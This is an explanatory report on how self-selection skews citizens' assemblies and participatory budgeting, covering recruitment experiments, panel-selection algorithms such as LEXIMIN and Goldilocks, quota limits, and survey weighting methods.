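People who thought wealth was fairly distributed registered at about half the rate of those who thought it unfair. The organisers expected this and reserved 12 of the 50 seats for people who thought it fair, in line with a national survey. This quota did not balance the panel on the related question of taxing wealth. After adjusting for demographic traits and views on fairness, the members' extra support for wealth and inheritance taxes was still 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale. Disslbacher and colleagues traced this extra support to who volunteered.

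Volunteers who were not picked averaged 0.50 on a 0-to-1 scale of political activity, such as demonstrating and signing petitions, compared with 0.35 for the general sample. After adjustment, the members were about as active as the general sample, but only 36 members answered these questions, so the similarity may be due to chance. Volunteers felt no more able than other Austrians to understand or influence politics.

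### Rewording the letter

A second Austrian study found that people who attended assemblies felt more in control of their lives than the wider population did. In autumn 2023 the federal government held nine one-day assemblies, one in each province, on what to learn from the Covid-19 pandemic. Attendees rated statements such as "I'm my own boss", which measure this personality trait, called locus of control. They averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, against 3.50 in a survey of the wider population, a large gap of more than 0.6 standard deviations. Age may explain a little of the gap, because the survey targeted people aged 18 to 59 while invitations went to people aged up to 89, and older attendees tended to score higher.

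Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, tested whether changing the invitation letter would attract a different mix of people. They randomly assigned 14,999 invited residents to one of three versions. The usual version stressed people's ideas and proposed solutions, while an "experience" version stressed their experiences and problems. A "voice" version told them that views differ, that personal perspectives count, and that it was important to hear from people who had seldom been heard. The researchers expected the "voice" version to seem the least demanding.

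The voice letter raised the number of acceptances by about 17% compared with the usual letter, while the experience letter made almost no difference. The 17% estimate is fragile. It only just passes the usual 5% significance test, and it relies on weighting provinces by population, which gives the most influence to Vienna, where the voice letter worked best. In an appendix table that mentions no such weights, the gain is about 7% and could easily be due to chance.

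Attendees recruited with the voice letter scored 0.13 points lower on locus of control than those recruited with the usual letter, or 0.18 lower after adjusting for gender and education. They were closer to the population average, but most of the 0.45-point gap remained.

The letter did not reduce the skew in education. Bechtold and colleagues had predicted that the gentler wording would help most among people without the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving certificate that gives access to university, but they report the opposite. Under the voice letter, the odds of accepting were about 2.7 times as high for people with the Matura as for people without it, compared with about 2.4 times across all three letters. Rewording a letter costs almost nothing, so even a small gain in volunteers is worth having, but an organiser who relied on this wording would probably get a pool with a slightly higher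 share of people with the Matura.

### Knocking on doors

So few people answer a letter that organisers invite 40 to 200 times as many people as they have seats, according to Democracy Technologies' *Achieving diversity in citizens assemblies*. Some German organisers also visit people selected by lottery, so that replies depend less on who opens official letters. In municipalities working with LOSLAND, a project that supports local citizens' assemblies, some recruiters talk with invited residents at the front door about their questions and doubts.

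In the interview *Exactly you are important*, one such recruiter describes trying to find out why a person does not want to come. Organisers can help with childcare, but shyness and lack of interest are harder to address, and the recruiter finds it difficult to know when persistence becomes pressure. Visits therefore seem best suited to some of the obstacles Jacquet heard about in Belgium, such as family commitments or not feeling competent. They would do less for people who think politicians use these events to manipulate the public.

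Hallo Bundestag's *Embedding Constituency Days in Politics* describes a plan for larger-scale outreach. The project brings about 25 randomly selected residents of a constituency together with their members of the German parliament for a day. Its recruiters concentrate on people who cannot vote, take little interest in politics or are disadvantaged. After trials in 2021 and 2023–24, the project plans 50 days with about 1,250 residents between 2026 and 2028. It reports gains in trust among participants who started with little, but gives no acceptance rates or costs, so its recruitment cannot be compared with a mailing.

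University researchers in a project called Rebooting Democracy designed a randomised trial in Southampton, England. They reasoned that being asked is one of the best predictors of whether people take part in politics. Organisers of the city's 2023 climate assembly sent 8,000 letters and received 201 expressions of interest (2.5%), according to Participedia's *Southampton Citizens Climate Assembly* (2025). The 37 members received £340 each, about £12,600 in total, plus help with travel and childcare.

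*Get out to Deliberate*, by Tabero, Khoban and colleagues, describes how nine canvassers set out to contact 1,224 of the households invited to an assembly, in the last ten days of registration. The researchers chose clusters of addresses at random so they could compare registration there with registration elsewhere. Canvassers reminded people about the assembly, answered questions and offered a short survey on why they had or hadn't registered. The summary describes the design but not the results.

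The trial was small for the effect it had to detect. At a registration rate of 2.5%, about 31 of the 1,224 households would have registered without a visit. If visits had raised registration by a quarter, about eight more people would have registered, a difference that chance could easily produce. Finding out whether visits worked better for people with little education would take a much larger trial.

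Other organisers pay professionals to find participants. For a British panel on distributed acoustic sensing, a technology that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations, a fieldwork company used local recruiters, who advertised through their databases and in local forums. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) reports that the company advised paying the £220 fee in cash to improve the chances of filling the quotas for people in lower social grades. Of the 50 people recruited, 48 attended all three workshops, but the recruiters did not invite a random sample. People on a recruiter's database have already shown that they like taking part in such things, and the participation rate cannot be calculated without a count of everyone who saw the advertisement.

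### Translated ballots and street voting

Participatory budgeting has no invitation list, so organisers do outreach by taking the ballot to people. District 38 in Brooklyn, which includes the immigrant neighbourhoods of Sunset Park and Red Hook, was one of New York's most active districts. Its council member, Carlos Menchaca, held workshops in Spanish and Chinese, and residents could vote from the age of 14. High school students collected project ideas, ran mobile polling places and staffed a voting site at a community centre, where posters explained each project.

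In 2015, 6,299 people voted there, twice as many as the year before, according to Gotham Gazette's *Community Engagement Prized by Participatory Budgeting Proponents*. That was about 4.8% of residents old enough to vote, compared with an average below 2% for New York's budget votes. Two-thirds of the ballots were in languages other than English. Almost a quarter of the voters could not have voted in an ordinary election because they were under 18 or not citizens.

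This is some of the best evidence that outreach can change who votes as well as how many do. Many of those residents could not have used an English ballot, and others were legally barred from voting in elections. However, nobody compared the district with a similar one that did less, and the figures don't show whether the newcomers were typical of their neighbourhoods. Student volunteers, for instance, tend to bring their friends. A large turnout also doesn't guarantee money for poorer residents. That year, a plan for better Wi-Fi in Red Hook's public housing won more than 3,000 votes, from nearly half of all voters, but wasn't funded because other projects had used up the budget.

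Outreach of this kind is expensive. Menchaca wanted the city to pay for more translation and literacy classes. Rory Lancman, a council member from Queens, thought the process took an "extraordinary amount of office time" without better results. Gotham Gazette gives no figure for the cost in either district. The journalist Bob Hardt argued that the process hurts poorer areas whose residents are not usually politically active. Menchaca replied that the result depends on whom the council member invites.

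Citywide totals are weaker evidence about outreach because the number of participating districts was growing too. *A Research and Evaluation Report on Participatory Budgeting in New York City*, published by OIDP, an international network of cities and organisations, reports that participation grew from 17,000 to more than 50,000 people in a single year. The number of districts rose from four in 2011–12 to 28 by 2016. If 28 districts shared 50,000 participants, each would have had about 1,800, not far above the 1,500 voters per district in the first year. OIDP also reports that 28% of voters were born outside the United States. More than a third of New Yorkers are, so immigrants were probably still underrepresented overall, despite districts like Menchaca's.

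Making voting more convenient does not guarantee high turnout. In Portugal's national participatory budget, people could vote online or by text message, and 71,125 did in 2018, or 0.7% of the population. In Rio Grande do Sul, online voting added many voters, but they were better educated than those who voted in person.

### Rewards for turnout

Some cities reward voters or their neighbourhoods. From 2016 to 2018, Gdynia in Poland funded an extra project in whichever district had the highest turnout. The number of voters fell each year, from 47,612 in 2015, before the reward, to 30,301 in 2018. The city also changed its ballot in 2016, from letting people choose any projects that fitted the budget to asking them to rank five, which may have put people off. In neighbouring Gdańsk, which had no such reward, the number of voters rose by about a third between 2016 and 2018, as its budget grew.

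Kraków entered its voters into a draw for 100 tablet computers in 2019, and 50,004 people voted. The next year, without the draw and during the pandemic, 44,800 voted. In 2021, still without the draw, 51,229 voted, slightly more than in 2019. Rome gave a bonus to its highest-turnout district in 2019, and 16,993 people, or 0.6% of residents, voted.

None of these cities ran a controlled test, so turnout might have fallen further without the rewards. A prize for the best district mainly motivates people who can bring out many others, such as club organisers and school heads, because one resident's vote hardly changes the chance of winning. Districts that already have strong networks are therefore most likely to win, and the extra project goes to a place where many people would have voted anyway. A city that wanted to reduce the skew could instead reward the district whose turnout had risen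 most from a low starting point.

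## How do organisers draw a balanced panel from an unbalanced pool?

Outreach rarely produces a pool that looks like the population, so organisers of citizens' assemblies correct the imbalance when they draw the panel. Suppose 100 people volunteer for 10 seats in a city where half of adults are graduates, and 80 of the volunteers are graduates. A plain lottery would give graduates about eight seats. Organisers prevent this with quotas, such as the example in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) of a 40-person panel that must include between 19 and 21 women.

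Balancing a panel on a single trait is easy, because organisers can hold a separate lottery in each group. Real assemblies balance several traits at once, and a typical medium-sized one has 20 to 30 quotas, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). Choosing a 70-year-old woman from the north without a degree fills one place in each of her age, sex, region and education quotas, which limits who else can be chosen. When quotas overlap, no known method is guaranteed to quickly find a valid panel or even establish whether one exists.

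### Filling one seat at a time

Before 2021, every selection program that Flanigan and colleagues had seen in use filled the panel one seat at a time. At each step, the program picked at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. Computer scientists call this a greedy method because it chooses one step at a time without planning the whole panel. It usually found a panel that met the quotas, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being picked.

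*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* measured people's chances of getting a seat in a simulation. The researchers copied the respondents to a British survey until they had an artificial population of 60 million, assigned each person a probability of volunteering, and drew panels from many random pools with the Sortition Foundation's greedy program. Some people had less than half the chance they would have had in an equal lottery, and others had 1.3 times the equal-lottery chance. The program raised the chances of people who belonged to several reluctant groups at once, but by too little, and it cut the chances of people who belonged to several keen groups by too much.

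Results from real pools were more extreme. Flanigan and colleagues ran the same program 10,000 times on each of ten pools from Europe and North America, and in nine of them some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. These were mostly people with many overrepresented traits. Such people volunteer more often than average, but not often enough to offset their low chance of selection. In a typical pool, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. With an average volunteering rate of 2% to 5%, even someone certain to volunteer would be at most 50 times as likely to do so as the average person.

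### Undoing self-selection with participation probabilities

The simulation study also proposes a different way to draw the panel. A volunteer from a group that seldom volunteers represents many similar people who declined, and so should have a better chance of a seat. If q is a person's participation probability, meaning the chance that they join the pool if invited, their chance of selection from the pool should be proportional to 1/q.

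Organisers first have to estimate q. If many volunteers live in cities, that may be because city dwellers are keen or because the country has many of them. The researchers distinguish between the two as they did for Climate Assembly UK, by comparing the pool with a background survey of the whole population. They also use the overall share of invited people who volunteered. Their model multiplies a baseline by one factor for each trait:

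q = baseline × factor for age × factor for education × factor for region × …

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a computer searches for the values that best explain the pool. The chance of selection is then

chance of a seat = number of seats × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over everyone in the pool)

In the city above, suppose graduates have a q of 4% and non-graduates a q of 1%.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
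|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 80 | 20 |
| Participation probability q | 4% | 1% |
| 1/q | 25 | 100 |
| Sum of 1/q for the group | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a seat | 10 × 25 / 4,000 = 0.0625 | 10 × 100 / 4,000 = 0.25 |
| Expected seats | 5 | 5 |

Each group gets five seats, in line with its share of the city. Everyone invited also had the same chance of a seat at the outset, 0.0025. This is the chance of volunteering times the chance of then being drawn, or 0.04 × 0.0625 for a graduate and 0.01 × 0.25 for a non-graduate. It also equals 10 seats divided by the 4,000 people the organisers must have invited to get this pool.

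The last step turns these chances into an actual panel. The program raises some of the fractions and lowers others until each is either 1 (a seat) or 0 (no seat). It keeps the overall total fixed throughout, and each group's total fixed for as long as it can. It makes random choices along the way so that each person's chance of a seat stays as calculated. A group can end up with more or fewer seats than its expected number, but the gap is never larger than the number of traits. For Climate Assembly UK's pool, with six traits, the largest gap was four seats. Organisers usually insist on a smaller gap, and often allow only the whole numbers on either side of a group's exact share.

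This method can balance combinations of traits that no quota mentions. If the estimates of q are right, young women without degrees, for example, will on average get their proportional share of seats. People who would always say yes also keep at least roughly the chance of selection they would have had if everyone accepted.

The method fails when a group has too few volunteers. If only two non-graduates had joined the pool, each with a q of 0.1%, and they had to fill five seats, the formula would give each of them a selection probability of 2.5, which is impossible. In simulations of a 110-seat panel, the method worked with as few as about 15,000 people invited, but below that most pools were unusable.

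The estimates could also be wrong, for example if the background survey is unrepresentative. The model assigns the same q to people with the same recorded traits, even if one follows politics closely and another avoids it. Some volunteers may dislike a lottery whose odds depend on a statistical model they can't check. Flanigan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on this method, conceded in a 2021 paper that its assumptions were incompatible with current practice.

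### LEXIMIN

Organisers instead adopted LEXIMIN, a method from the 2021 paper that needs no estimate of q. It takes the pool and quotas as given and raises the lowest chance of selection in the pool as far as the quotas allow. It then raises the next lowest as far as possible, and so on.

The program chooses a set of valid panels and gives each a probability. A volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include him or her. There are usually far too many possible panels to list, but a small set is always enough to reach the fairest chances. The program therefore adds panels one at a time, choosing the one that would improve fairness most, and stops when no other panel would help. On a laptop this took between one second and 67 minutes. The table compares the two methods on five of the ten real pools.

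| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, greedy | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Across the ten pools, the lowest chance of selection that LEXIMIN gave any volunteer ranged from 26% to 65% of the average. In a typical pool, the greedy program gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. The greedy program did fairly well only in the pool of 70, where the quotas hardly restricted the choice.

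Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned LEXIMIN's list into 1,000 equally likely panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them.

The Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021. Panelot, a free website that offers LEXIMIN and related methods, drew 1,071 assemblies on 294 days in 2024 and 2025, according to Flanigan and Volić. That total probably includes trial runs, since the main international databases together record only "well over a thousand" such events over several decades.

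LEXIMIN makes chances of selection more equal only among people who volunteered, so any slack in the quotas favours the groups that volunteer most. If the quotas in the example fix five seats for graduates and five for others, LEXIMIN gives the same result as the 1/q method. If the organisers instead allow five or six graduates, LEXIMIN would always seat six, because graduates have the lowest chances in the pool. That would raise a graduate's chance from 6.25% to 7.5% and lower everyone else's from 25% to 20%. This is fairer to the volunteers but not to the city, where an invited graduate would now be 1.5 times as likely as an invited non-graduate to get a seat. Organisers who use LEXIMIN therefore have good reason to keep their quotas tight.

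### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Volunteers usually describe themselves on a form, and people from scarce groups are more likely to be selected, which gives others a reason to lie. With five seats for each group, a graduate in the example who claimed not to have a degree would be one of 21 apparent non-graduates, and their chance of selection would rise from 6.25% to 23.8%.

LEXIMIN can make the reward for misreporting traits much larger, because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024, *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*). Volunteers who guess which combination of traits the quotas most need can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat by claiming those traits. An alternative called Minimax keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which removes most of the incentive to misreport but often leaves many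 volunteers with no chance.

Baharav and Flanigan's own method, Goldilocks, controls both ends by making this sum as small as possible:

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

In most of the real pools they tested, the algorithm's lowest selection chances were nearly as high as LEXIMIN's and its highest nearly as low as Minimax's. Their analysis assumes that liars know the algorithm and everyone else's traits, which they admit may seem very pessimistic. Organisers can check an age or an address, but not whether someone is really unconcerned about climate change, so quotas on opinion are probably the easiest to exploit. A bigger pool reduces the gain from lying. With 800 graduates and 200 others competing for the same ten seats, a graduate who lied about their education would gain about two percentage points instead of 17.5.

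### Dropouts and alternates

A balanced panel can become unbalanced before the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates in 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often. Many of these groups are also less likely to volunteer, so self-selection lowers their numbers both in the pool and on the panel.

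Some organisers pay a complete duplicate panel to attend the first day, while others add extra members from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each panel member's probability of dropping out, and simulate many possible sets of dropouts. They then choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On real data, this method produced better-balanced panels with fewer alternates than current practice, although they describe the dropout records as far from ideal.

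*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) found that this approach often guarantees some volunteers a place, which undermines the lottery. The approach also assumes that people drop out independently of one another, but bad weather or a confusing email may put off many at once. Their program chooses a panel that should stay balanced after dropouts, keeps every volunteer's chance within limits that the organisers set, and allows for errors in the estimated dropout rates. In their tests, overestimating these errors did more harm than underestimating them.

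### As much randomness as the quotas allow

LEXIMIN and Goldilocks work from a short list of panels, which can have odd effects. For example, two volunteers might appear on exactly the same panels, so that either both get seats or neither does. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore designed a program, MaxEntropy, that makes every valid panel equally likely. Organisers can explain it as drawing the required number of names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw meets them all. This would take far too long in practice, so the program first counts the panels that meet as many of the quotas as it can handle, then uses the counts to draw from those panels. It worked on 78 of 86 real assembly pools. It gave volunteers more equal chances than the greedy program did, but less equal chances than LEXIMIN did. A second version, FairMaxEntropy, can come close to LEXIMIN's chances while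 spreading the draw over many more panels.

De Azevedo and Gölz also left out one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checked how often the panels met them anyway. Their programs did so more often than the short-list methods, which could not meet some of the omitted quotas because no panel on their lists satisfied them. This is an advantage because organisers always leave some traits out. But a more random draw still reflects the pool's imbalance. If the example allowed five or six graduates, MaxEntropy would pick six about four times in five, because there are about four times as many possible panels with six graduates as with five.

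In Germany, local authorities keep the population registers, so organisers must choose which municipalities to ask before they can invite anyone. They treat each of the 42 combinations of federal state and municipality size separately, and *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops algorithms for making this choice. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how permanent assemblies, which regularly replace their panels, can over time represent groups too small to earn a seat on every panel, while still giving larger groups their proportional share each time.

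### What quotas leave out

A quota for women and a quota for graduates do not guarantee seats for women graduates. A ten-person panel with five women and five graduates meets both quotas even if all the graduates are men. Organisers could set quotas for combinations of traits, but there are soon more combinations than seats. Spada and Peixoto calculate that with four traits of five equal groups each, plus gender, a panel would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 members to include one person from every combination. If one of those traits included a minority of 10%, a proportional panel would need 2,500. In the one pool where Flanigan and colleagues checked, LEXIMIN represented combinations of traits about as accurately as the greedy program did.

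No selection method can seat people who are missing from the pool. Climate Assembly UK, for example, found only four residents who were unconcerned about climate change. Quotas also can't correct for traits that organisers don't record. Suppose half of graduates and half of non-graduates are interested in politics, and in both groups the interested half is four times as likely to volunteer. Then 80% of the volunteers in each group will be interested in politics, and on average 80% of the panel will be too, however carefully the organisers balance education. The 1/q method would not help, because it would estimate the same q for all graduates, whether or not they are interested in politics.

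Organisers can also select on opinions. For *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies*, Yuille, Broad and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people in Britain by lottery and balanced them on political views and concern about climate change, along with age, gender, ethnicity, disability, occupation and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. In votes held over two years, 84% of members supported cutting the country's energy demand by at least 37% between 2025 and 2050, provided governments made the changes practical and fair.

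Selecting on climate concern keeps the panel from being made up only of environmentalists, but it does not make the 84% an estimate of British opinion. All the members lived within 90 minutes of central Manchester, and they agreed to attend 28 online workshops and eight full days in person, which few people of any politics would do. The listed criteria did not include education, the trait with the strongest effect on volunteering for Climate Assembly UK, though occupation may partly stand in for it. A quota on one opinion can also leave a closely related opinion skewed. Austria's Good Council had a quota for views on whether wealth is fairly distributed, but its members' views on taxing wealth were still skewed.

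### Can a panel of 40 speak for a country?

Spada and Peixoto, who support assemblies, argue that organisers should stop justifying them as representative of the population. They see four obstacles to representativeness. Incomplete population lists affect who can enter the pool, and low acceptance rates affect who does. The other two, small size and group effects, would remain even if everyone accepted.

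The median event in the OECD's database has 40 participants, few enough that chance alone can produce a panel whose majority differs from the public's. Members also influence one another, so two equally representative panels could hear the same evidence and reach different conclusions because of who spoke first or most persuasively. To find out what a whole population would decide after such a discussion, organisers would therefore have to run many panels on the same question and combine the results.

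Spada and Peixoto dispute organisers' frequent claim that stratified selection makes up for small numbers, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a policy, and the city has equal numbers of each, so 60% of residents support it. A purely random panel of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Fixing 20 seats for each group would reduce it only to about 14, even though education is strongly related to opinion here. The quota does much more against self-selection. If 80% of the pool were graduates, a panel with the same mix would show 72% support on average, and the quota removes that 12-point error. Quotas therefore work well against a skew in recorded traits, but they are a poor substitute for more members. Spada and Peixoto add that somebody has to choose the traits, and that people may question an assembly's legitimacy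 if organisers don't justify the choice.

### Supermajorities and comparisons with other methods

Some practitioners rely on a high voting threshold. Kyle Redman, who designs and runs assemblies, points out in *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters with Spada and Peixoto, that many assemblies require 80% support before they adopt a recommendation. Even if that figure overstated public support by nearly 30 points, most of the public would still be in favour.

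Spada and Peixoto object that such a rule favours the status quo, because it blocks changes that 60% or 70% of the public might want. It may also encourage shallow agreement and discourage members with minority views. Their most important objection is that someone who never joined might have made an argument that changed everyone's mind, so even a unanimous vote may not show what a fuller group would have decided. The threshold is still reasonable protection against adopting an unpopular proposal by accident.

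Advocates also say that assemblies include a wider range of people than open meetings do. Spada and Peixoto agree that this is typically true, but attribute it partly to money, since assemblies may spend tens of thousands of dollars on recruitment. They know of only one study that compared two similar processes, one with random invitations and one open to all, and it found little difference in inclusiveness. One study can't settle the matter, so it is still unclear how much of the advantage comes from the lottery and how much from the recruitment budget.

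### What advocates reply

Redman accepts that assemblies are not "statistically representative" but defends calling them "broadly representative". Redman thinks a panel doesn't need a member for every combination of traits, and that a panel large enough to include them all could not hold a proper discussion. Redman also wants members to be paid more, and has proposed A$3,000 each for a housing assembly in Australia with eight weekend meetings.

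Some supporters go further and blame low acceptance on poor design. Equality by Lot, a blog on selecting decision-makers by lottery, carried the DemocracySpot article in which Peixoto and Spada first made their case. One commenter there argued that response rates "could be very high" if assemblies had real power, paid enough and accommodated members' circumstances. Another asked whether assemblies were more or less representative than the bodies that govern now.

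Higher pay and more power would probably bring in more volunteers, but the Good Council offered both and its pool was still far from balanced. Even mandatory service may not produce a balanced group. Spada and Peixoto cite research showing that American juries, which are compulsory, often have too many white, older and educated members. The comparison with parliaments is partly fair, but voters can remove a parliament, whereas an assembly's claim to speak for people rests largely on its make-up.

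### Using a lottery for narrower purposes

The most ambitious of Spada and Peixoto's three suggestions is to run many independent panels on the same question and combine their conclusions. This is expensive, and it becomes hard to manage when panels write their own proposals. If 100 groups each proposed one idea, every group would have 100 ideas to discuss. Spada and Peixoto add that AI might help manage discussions on that scale, but that it has not yet solved the problem of people refusing to take part.

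They prefer two more modest uses, the first of which is to correct a known exclusion. In Vancouver, an earlier round of planning for the Grandview-Woodland neighbourhood had failed to recruit renters, so the organisers of its 2014 assembly used a stratified draw designed to bring them in. Success is easier to judge here, because organisers need only check whether renters came and whether they had a real say.

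The other reason to use a lottery is to keep organised groups from taking over. In 2009 the White House invited Americans to submit questions for President Obama online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. About 92,000 people cast 3.6 million votes. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, during a severe recession, after a campaign by a group that favoured legalisation. A lottery makes this much harder, because a campaign can't choose who receives an invitation. This protection doesn't depend on the panel matching the population, but it is strongest when many of those invited accept. If only 4% accept, but committed campaigners nearly always do, a group that makes up 1% of the population could supply about a fifth of the pool.

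## When can weighting repair a skewed sample?

Quotas and lotteries help organisers who can choose among volunteers. An organiser who already has answers from the people who took part can only adjust those answers, usually by weighting, as polling companies routinely do. Weighting works only if participants resemble non-participants with the same traits.

### How post-stratification works

The simplest method is post-stratification. The analyst sorts participants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

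weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 30% of a city's adults are graduates, but graduates make up 600 of the 1,000 people who answer an online consultation. Among these participants, 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a proposal.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Participants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
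| Weight | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 | |
| Supporters, unweighted | 480 | 160 | 640 (64%) |
| Supporters, weighted | 240 | 280 | 520 (52%) |

Weighting lowers support by 12 points because graduates were both overrepresented and more supportive of the proposal. If graduates and non-graduates had held the same views, weighting would not have changed the result.

Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it leans more heavily on fewer people. A common approximation for the loss is

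effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,375, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 1,375, or about 727. The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.6 points. This figure covers only the loss of precision, whereas Meng's effective sample size also counts bias. The loss is small here, but it grows quickly with the skew. If 950 of the 1,000 participants had been graduates, each of the 50 others would have had a weight of 14, and the effective sample size would have been about 101.

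Cities often know how many residents are graduates and how many are over 60, but not how many are both. Raking needs only the total for each trait. It adjusts the weights until the sample matches the census on education, then adjusts them again to match on age. The second adjustment puts education slightly off, so raking repeats the adjustments until every trait matches.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate support among people with each combination of traits. When a combination has few participants, the model also uses data from similar groups. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each by that combination's share of the population.

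All these methods must match the sample to the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI assistants, and explains that weighting them to match all adults would have introduced bias by making the sample look more like people who don't use AI. A city consulting bus passengers would have the same problem if it weighted them to match all its residents.

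### What the weights can't correct

Post-stratification assumes that within each group, participants hold the same views on average as non-participants. Suppose in the example that only 30% of the non-graduates who stayed away support the proposal. If participants are a tiny part of the city, true support is about 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. Weighting has reduced the error from 19 points to seven, but the result still wrongly shows a majority in favour. Weighting on education can't reveal the remaining error, because the sample contains only the non-graduates who took part. In the bias formula, weighting removes the link between opinion and taking part that is due to education, but not any link within each education group.

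Weighting can also make a result worse. Suppose instead that 60% of the non-graduates who stayed away support the proposal, perhaps because the non-graduates who took part were mostly local opponents. True support is then about 66%. The raw figure of 64% is close to this because two errors nearly cancel out. The sample has too many graduates, and its non-graduates are less supportive than non-graduates in general. Weighting corrects only the first error, which moves the estimate to 52%.

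### How much bias does weighting remove?

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested how well weighting corrects such samples for the Pew Research Center. They used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that run online opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, and compared the answers with 24 figures from high-quality federal surveys. Before weighting, the answers differed from the federal figures by an average of 8.4 percentage points. No weighting procedure they tested brought the average error below six points, so even the best removed only about 30% of it.

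The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party identification, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographic traits reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points, while more complex methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews, with raking on both sets of traits, cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3. The study did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for each question and so might do better on a single important question.

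The panels were least accurate on political engagement, with an average error of 22.3 points. Demographic weighting reduced the error by only 2.9 points, while weighting that included the political traits brought it down to 10.6. This is a problem for civic consultations, because the people who answer them are probably also unusually engaged, and organisers usually have only demographic figures to weight by. No government survey measures partisanship or ideology, so Mercer and colleagues had to combine several surveys and fill the gaps statistically. A city that wanted to weight by interest in local politics would probably have to survey a random sample of residents first, and could then just ask them about the proposal.

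*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of methods for election polling, reaches a broadly similar conclusion. It reports that weighting reduces bias in some cases but does not eliminate it, and that weighting works best when it uses traits that strongly predict the answer.

von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official Covid-19 vaccination records. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether weighting helps, and some had found that it reduced accuracy. In the German data it generally helped. Even with all the weights the surveys supplied, however, the median error was 9.8 points for adults under 60 and 6.2 points for older people. Some online opt-in surveys did well, but their accuracy varied widely. The official records may contain errors too, so not all of the gap is necessarily the surveys' fault.

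Weighting can leave large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* examined two surveys of first-dose vaccine uptake in India between May and September 2021. A weighted online survey with a median sample of 25,000 overstated uptake by 37 percentage points on average. A smaller survey, with a median sample of 2,700, overstated it by 14 points.

### Estimating who is speaking on social media

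Social media posts are harder to weight because researchers usually don't know who wrote them. *Quantifying participation biases on social media* (Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi, 2023) introduces a way to estimate the mix of people in a discussion without identifying anyone. The method starts from a representative survey of what each group thinks. If 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a proposal, and 64% of the people posting do, then graduates must be 60% of those posting.

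For gun control, the researchers used four groups, Democratic and Republican men and women. In one survey, 92% of Democratic women but only 20% of Republican men thought it more important to control gun violence than to protect gun rights. The model combines several such questions and allows for errors in measuring opinion from posts. Twitter's users leaned Democratic and included equal numbers of men and women, but the model estimated that slightly more Republicans than Democrats, and more men than women, discussed guns.

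That estimate assumes, as post-stratification does, that people in a group who post think like those who don't. If 30% of all non-graduates supported the proposal but 40% of the non-graduates who posted did, the method would put graduates at 68% of those posting when the true figure was 60%. Similarly, the apparent surplus of Republicans could arise partly because Democrats who post about guns are less keen on gun control than other Democrats.

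In simulations where the researchers knew the true mix, their method recovered it accurately. This doesn't show how far weighting by the estimated mix would reduce bias in a measure of public opinion. The method also needs a representative survey on the same topic, as Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* acknowledges, and such a survey already measures what the public thinks. The method would mainly be useful for tracking changes between surveys.

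### Careless and fake answers

Weighting also assumes that answers are accurate. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for making opt-in samples more representative generally make this assumption, although other research has found substantial errors in the answers.

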